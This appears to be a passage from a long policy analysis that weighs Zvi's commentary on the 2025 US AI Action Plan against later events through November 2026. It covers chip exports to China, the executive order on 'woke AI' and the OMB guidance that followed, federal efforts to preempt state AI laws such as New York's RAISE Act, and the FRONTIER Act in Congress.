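Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that three contests were going on. American politicians wanted the prestige of winning, as in the space race. China's leaders wanted economic strength and influence. The companies building AGI were racing toward something that they did not know how to control and that might kill everyone. Zvi mostly agreed but thought many American officials had the narrower goal of market share, mainly for chips. He said he believed this because the officials kept saying so.

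Chip exports were at the center of Zvi's long argument with Sacks. Zvi described the policy as a call to sacrifice the future "in order to maximize Nvidia's market share". He argued that who runs a chip, and for whose benefit, matters much more than who made it. Factories could not meet demand, he argued, so every chip America sold abroad left one fewer for its own use.

The administration wants to export AI so that other countries depend on American technology. According to the plan's text, as reproduced by AGORA, failing to meet foreign demand would be "an unforced error" because countries that could not buy American technology would turn to America's rivals. The plan proposes selling the full "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. Kratsios wanted to simplify this for foreign governments by offering a single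 package, with loans from federal development-finance agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation added that customers who joined American ecosystems would also adopt American governance standards, which would help the United States keep its lead.

Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS pointed to the precedent of Huawei, which often beat Western rivals in selling 4G and 5G networks because it bundled equipment with financing and continuing support. Janet Egan, also of CNAS, argued that American companies had concentrated on frontier models and neglected the practical applications that many countries want most, which left an opening for China. Chilukuri added that foreign governments already worry about relying on American cloud companies, and that talk of "dominance" gives them another reason to hesitate.

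Zvi denied that there was any stack to export, because chips and models are not tied together. He argued that a customer who buys one can "switch on an hour's notice" to another supplier's version of the other. He did not think China had a rival package either. Chinese developers offered open models, but people mostly ran them on American chips, and China did not make enough chips for itself. He cited the research group Epoch AI's figures that Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million processors to China.

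His technical point weakens the claim that exports create lasting dependence, but it does not fully answer Chilukuri. Huawei's customers bought credit and support as well as equipment, and a government with a long loan and a service contract cannot switch suppliers in an hour, even if it can move its software that quickly. Zvi granted that such packages are real products, but he called them ordinary marketing that Microsoft, Amazon and Google could manage without public money.

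### Chips for China

Zvi had nothing but praise for the plan's proposals on enforcing export controls. The government would explore location verification, which checks that a chip is not in a forbidden country. The Commerce Department would work with intelligence agencies to find out where smugglers were diverting chips. It would also write new controls on the components of chip-making machines, since existing rules covered the major systems but left out many of the parts. He wrote "Bravo" and called the section a pleasant surprise "given what else the administration has been up to".

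He was referring to the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits for China. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later. Allowing the sales was hard to reconcile with the plan, which treats denying computing power to adversaries as a matter of national security and proposes exports to allies. Geoff Gertz at CNAS wrote that the decision had left allies unsure what the American strategy was, just as the plan asked them to adopt matching controls.

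Anthropic made the technical case against the sales. Newer reasoning models give better answers when they do more computing on each question, and a chip's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it moves data in and out of memory, limits how much they can do. Huawei made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but it struggled to make enough of them, and no Chinese chip matched the H20's bandwidth. Selling China the H20 would therefore relieve a shortage that China could not yet solve alone. Anthropic also argued that China would keep trying to make its own chips even if it could buy American ones. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it had an interest in the outcome.

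Kratsios said the rules were sound and the real problem was too few resources to enforce them. Zvi asked why, in that case, the government kept waiving them. He accepted that some chips were weak enough to sell to China but thought the H20 was far too powerful. He also objected that Kratsios seemed to worry less about smuggling than about Chinese front companies using legally exported chips. Transformer had just cited a *Financial Times* investigation that found at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China in recent months.

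The administration has since gone much further than the H20, clearing other chips for export to China, including Nvidia's more powerful H200. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) described export records that a House committee released in November 2026, covering licenses for Nvidia and AMD chips approved between December 2025 and May 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

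Few of these chips had reached China by the summer. The House records carry the label "Approved, not shipped", and AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s. China was partly responsible. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported in August that Beijing had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese companies could still use chips in data centers abroad, so deliveries to the mainland may understate what they gain.

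James also judged that the sales had come too late for Nvidia, because Chinese-made chips already dominated the Chinese market. Zvi's description of China as having hardly any chips of its own is therefore out of date. But the dominance of Chinese-made chips also counts against the hope that exports would keep China dependent on American technology, and it fits Anthropic's prediction. The policy has not changed in response. In late November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions on selling older Nvidia chips to China were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

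## The two warnings, on political neutrality and state laws, and what followed

Two provisions worried Zvi. The one on "ideological bias" came with a full legal text, an executive order, but he had only a few sentences from which to judge the one on state laws.

### The order on "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), opens with complaints that one AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, in pictures users requested, and that another answered that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order attributes these outputs to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it defines broadly enough to include "transgenderism" and the idea of unconscious bias.

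Agencies may buy only language models that developers built in line with the two Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

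The order applies only to federal purchases. Vendors can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions its developer gives it), specifications or evaluations. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights. The order also requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs agency spending and procurement, to make appropriate exceptions for national security systems. Contracts must require the vendor to pay for taking the model out of service if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the rules and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time.

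Zvi did not object to a related proposal to delete references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from government guidance, since that left the guidance neutral. He considered a demand for neutral models riskier. He thought the Biden administration had pushed its own idea of fairness, and he feared that Trump's would make the same mistake in reverse. Each party might then insist on its own definition of "unbiased", and probably no model could satisfy both.

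He also doubted that the White House had thought through the neutrality principle. He wrote that almost every model comes out center-left and modestly libertarian because they all learn from the same internet and the same reality. A developer who obeyed the ban on deliberate steering would still have a model that many Republicans considered biased. His explanation for the models' politics is incomplete, because developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which can shift a model's politics unintentionally. But his practical point still holds, because the order forbids only judgments that developers encode on purpose.

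The details of the order made Zvi "a lot less worried". He liked that it applied only to procurement and specified what the government should avoid buying, instead of imposing a positive duty of fairness on developers. He thought disclosure made compliance "really easy". He read the truth-seeking principle as requiring accuracy, and joked that the model most at risk was OpenAI's o3, which he considered a habitual liar.

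He therefore expected no change in procurement. He wrote that if something did go wrong, it would be because of a further order or a clear overreach, and he gave one possible example of overreach. Nick Moran had noticed the reference to "transgenderism" and asked what a model would have to say about it to count as truthful. Mackenzie Arnold, an AI policy lawyer who found the two principles reasonable, replied that stretching truthfulness that far would be a major overreach and that OMB should rule it out. Zvi thought people should start to worry if officials made such arguments.

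Supporters of the order were already describing it in stronger terms than its text used. Sacks said he had called the conservative activist Christopher Rufo for a definition of "woke", and announced that the government would not buy "WokeAI". Zvi was happy to let them claim victory. He wrote that, depending on the definition, either no major model was woke or all of them were, including xAI's Grok.

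Democrats in Congress feared that developers would hear the bolder version. In a statement the day after the signing, they said they supported models trained on facts and science but called a fixation on "anti-woke" inputs by definition not neutral. They summed up the message to developers as "align with Trump's ideology or pay the price". Zvi found it "highly reasonable" to worry that this was the intention, though he still thought the order as written was acceptable. He was less comfortable about a week later, after the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had announced a "bias monitor" for the broadcaster CBS as part of a merger deal. Zvi asked readers to imagine a Democratic administration appointing one for Fox.

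### What changed in federal contracts

OMB issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), by the agency's director, Russell Vought, sets a low minimum for what agencies must request from anyone selling a language model: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Developers commonly produce the first three anyway, and a general email inbox can satisfy the fourth.

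An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for system prompts, descriptions of safety filters and the results of bias tests, such as tests that give a model matching prompts on political topics. It may ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, including US states and foreign countries. A developer might therefore have to tell a federal buyer how it adapted a model to a California law.

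The guidance has some firmer terms. Agencies should treat the requirements as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies must put the requirements into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encouraged the agencies that run them to apply the principles where they could. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

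The law firm Crowell & Moring advised vendors to check the new clauses carefully because of the risk of termination (*In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). In a May 2026 letter, the Department of Energy explained that agencies must include the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models.

Taken literally, Zvi's prediction was wrong, because the contracts changed. He was right that the order would be easy to comply with, at least on paper. Neither the guidance nor the Energy Department's letter shows whether an agency has rejected a model, or a developer has altered one, because of the principles, which is the more important test. Vought dropped the words "such as DEI" from the neutrality principle but repeated the order's definition of truth-seeking almost word for word. He neither adopted nor ruled out the expansive reading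 that Arnold had warned about.

The government took its harshest known action against an AI vendor through a different mechanism, a supply-chain risk designation. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon had applied it to Anthropic after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that a California court had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

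This dispute was about how the military could use a model and did not depend on the Unbiased AI Principles, so it does not count against Zvi's forecast about the order. It does lend some support to the Democrats' fear that a company could suffer for disagreeing with the administration. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress forbid the government from coercing AI providers into changing content for partisan reasons. Zvi welcomed the idea in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, but added that the executive branch was "currently doing exactly this" and could stop without a new law.

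### Money for states with the right laws

The plan has two main ways to pressure states. OMB would work with agencies that distribute AI-related funds so that they consider a state's "regulatory climate" when awarding them. The FCC would review whether state AI rules interfere with its legal duties. The plan also promises to respect "states' rights to pass prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but does not define "prudent", "burdensome" or "unduly restrictive".

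Zvi had no objection to agencies checking whether a state's rules would waste their money, and thought they should already be doing so. His view depended on which laws officials had in mind. He would have been glad to see them target state bills on algorithmic discrimination, which try to stop AI systems from treating people unfairly because of race, sex or similar traits, and rules that make it hard to build data centers and power lines. But he would have been worried if they targeted laws like New York's RAISE Act, a frontier model safety bill that the state legislature had passed in June 2025.

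Trump's remarks at the launch event gave Zvi reason to expect the worse version. Trump called for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states" and told the companies they could not have one state holding them up. Zvi wrote that people who ask for a single standard often stop the states from setting any, then propose a federal one that lets developers do whatever they like.

Kratsios was more measured a few days later. According to Peter Wildeford's summary, he said the administration would use executive powers to discourage state rules, but that a lasting solution needed an act of Congress. Zvi acknowledged that discouraging state laws was milder than the moratorium. He still worried about how far the administration would go to discourage them, and he did not believe it meant to pursue a meaningful federal standard.

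The congressional Democrats also objected to this part of the plan. They feared that states would have to give up protecting the public to keep federal money, while Washington offered nothing to replace their laws. Zvi called this a valid worry but thought that neither the plan nor the executive orders were its main source.

### The order of December 2025

Before issuing an executive order against state AI laws, the administration tried again to act through Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* describes a draft of the order that began circulating publicly on 19 November 2025. The White House reportedly held it back while Congress considered putting preemption into the annual defense bill. That attempt failed, and Trump signed a revised order on 11 December, the same day OMB issued its guidance on neutral models.

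Executive Order 14365 directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 2026. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) expected the list to include laws requiring bias tests, impact assessments and transparency. States with onerous laws would lose access to the money in a federal broadband program that wasn't needed for building networks. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation* reported that the final order, unlike the draft, made exceptions for child safety, some data center laws and states' own use of AI. The exceptions thus covered some of the construction rules that Zvi would have been glad to see challenged, but not laws on frontier safety.

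The order could not cancel any state law by itself, as the Institute for Law & AI pointed out. It directed federal agencies to look for ways to do so later. Even a sympathetic commentary, *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*, questioned whether the FCC had the legal authority to set a national standard for AI disclosures. It also noted that the order required the agency only to open an inquiry.

The plan was probably a minor cause of these events. Mondaq's *The Federal AI Preemption Push* lists it among the policies the order builds on, and the order did use both of the plan's methods, federal money and the FCC. But the White House had supported the moratorium before the plan existed, and the immediate reason for the order seems to have been the second failure in Congress. The order also added a litigation task force. Zvi was therefore largely right to look for the danger outside the plan. However,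 the plan's promise to respect prudent laws did little to restrain anyone, which fits Habryka's argument that officials would interpret vague provisions by the plan's overall message.

#### A new argument about truth

The December order also contained an argument close to one Zvi had said was a reason to worry. According to ZwillGen, the order treats state laws against algorithmic discrimination as forcing companies to alter their models' "truthful outputs". On this reasoning, if a model's answer accurately reflects its data, a company that changes the answer to treat groups more equally makes it less true and so deceives its customers. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and the order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when that ban overrides state law. The FTC had previously warned companies that biased algorithms could get them into legal trouble.

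In July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement along these lines. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the statement's conclusion that federal rules would displace a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

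Officials had thus begun to use a broad idea of truth against state laws that Zvi had been willing to see go. He had feared they would use it against companies selling models to the government. He could consistently welcome the result and still dislike the reasoning, since a government that decides which outputs count as truthful could later apply the same idea to the models it buys.

### New York and Colorado

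New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order. According to Gizmodo's *New York State Just Put Itself on a Legal Collision Course*, the act requires AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow procedures for preventing "critical harm", and to report safety problems within 72 hours. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, allows 15 days.

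Hochul had first tried to weaken the bill by proposing to replace its text with that of California's SB 53, according to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. An anonymous source complained that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she reportedly signed the original bill after lawmakers agreed to amend it in the new year, bringing it closer to SB 53. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) cited reports that the law would take effect on 1 January 2027.

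DLA Piper (2025) suggested that Hochul's changes might be an early effect of Trump's order. Her proposal was public before Trump signed the order, so the order itself cannot have prompted it, but the draft had been circulating for weeks and may have influenced her. The law that Zvi most wanted to protect survived the year, though in a weaker form than the legislature had first passed.

Colorado retreated further. Its AI Act of 2024 was mainly about algorithmic discrimination, which made it a less worrying target from Zvi's point of view. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law, but the state replaced it before any court ruled. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mostly on giving people notice, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but the legislature had amended the law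 before, so some of the pressure came from within Colorado.

### The fight moves to Congress

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page outline of the AI law it wanted from Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026), described it as building on both the December order and the Action Plan. The outline covered child safety, energy costs, copyright and free speech, and it asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Under the proposal, states would keep their general consumer protection laws, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI, but they could not regulate AI development or penalize developers when other people broke the law with their models.

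Zvi considered the outline an improvement on the moratorium. It accepted that Congress makes policy by passing laws, and he thought its section on free speech was excellent. But he could not support it, because it would remove state laws where they mattered most and replace them with "essentially nothing". It mentioned the dangers of frontier models only as a matter of national security, required no transparency from developers and opposed any new federal regulator. He called it largely an attempt to kill SB 53 and the RAISE Act. By then the administration was seeking to block the frontier safety laws he had hoped it would leave alone, which met the condition he had set in July 2025.

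Others who follow AI policy were more favorable. Dean Ball supported the framework and singled out the same free-speech section. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation thought the framework was much better than a rival bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, and Zvi strongly agreed. Zvi also said he would change his mind if an otherwise well-written bill included an exception for state laws on frontier risks.

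Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to write a bill that offered more. Their first draft, in June 2026, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

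On 23 July, exactly a year after the Action Plan, they and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require frontier developers, depending on their size, to publish descriptions of their models, have plans for managing risk, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The bill addresses much of Zvi's complaint about the March outline, since it would create federal duties in the areas where it restricts the states. But it could still override stricter state laws.

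In November, Trahan proposed to fix that with what she calls "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. New York could then probably keep its 72-hour deadline if Congress chose a longer one, although Broadband Breakfast noted that someone would have to decide which laws count as more protective. Her version will have better prospects in the House after Democrats take control in January 2027. As of late November 2026, the administration's attempts to override state laws still rested on an executive order, a legislative outline and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.
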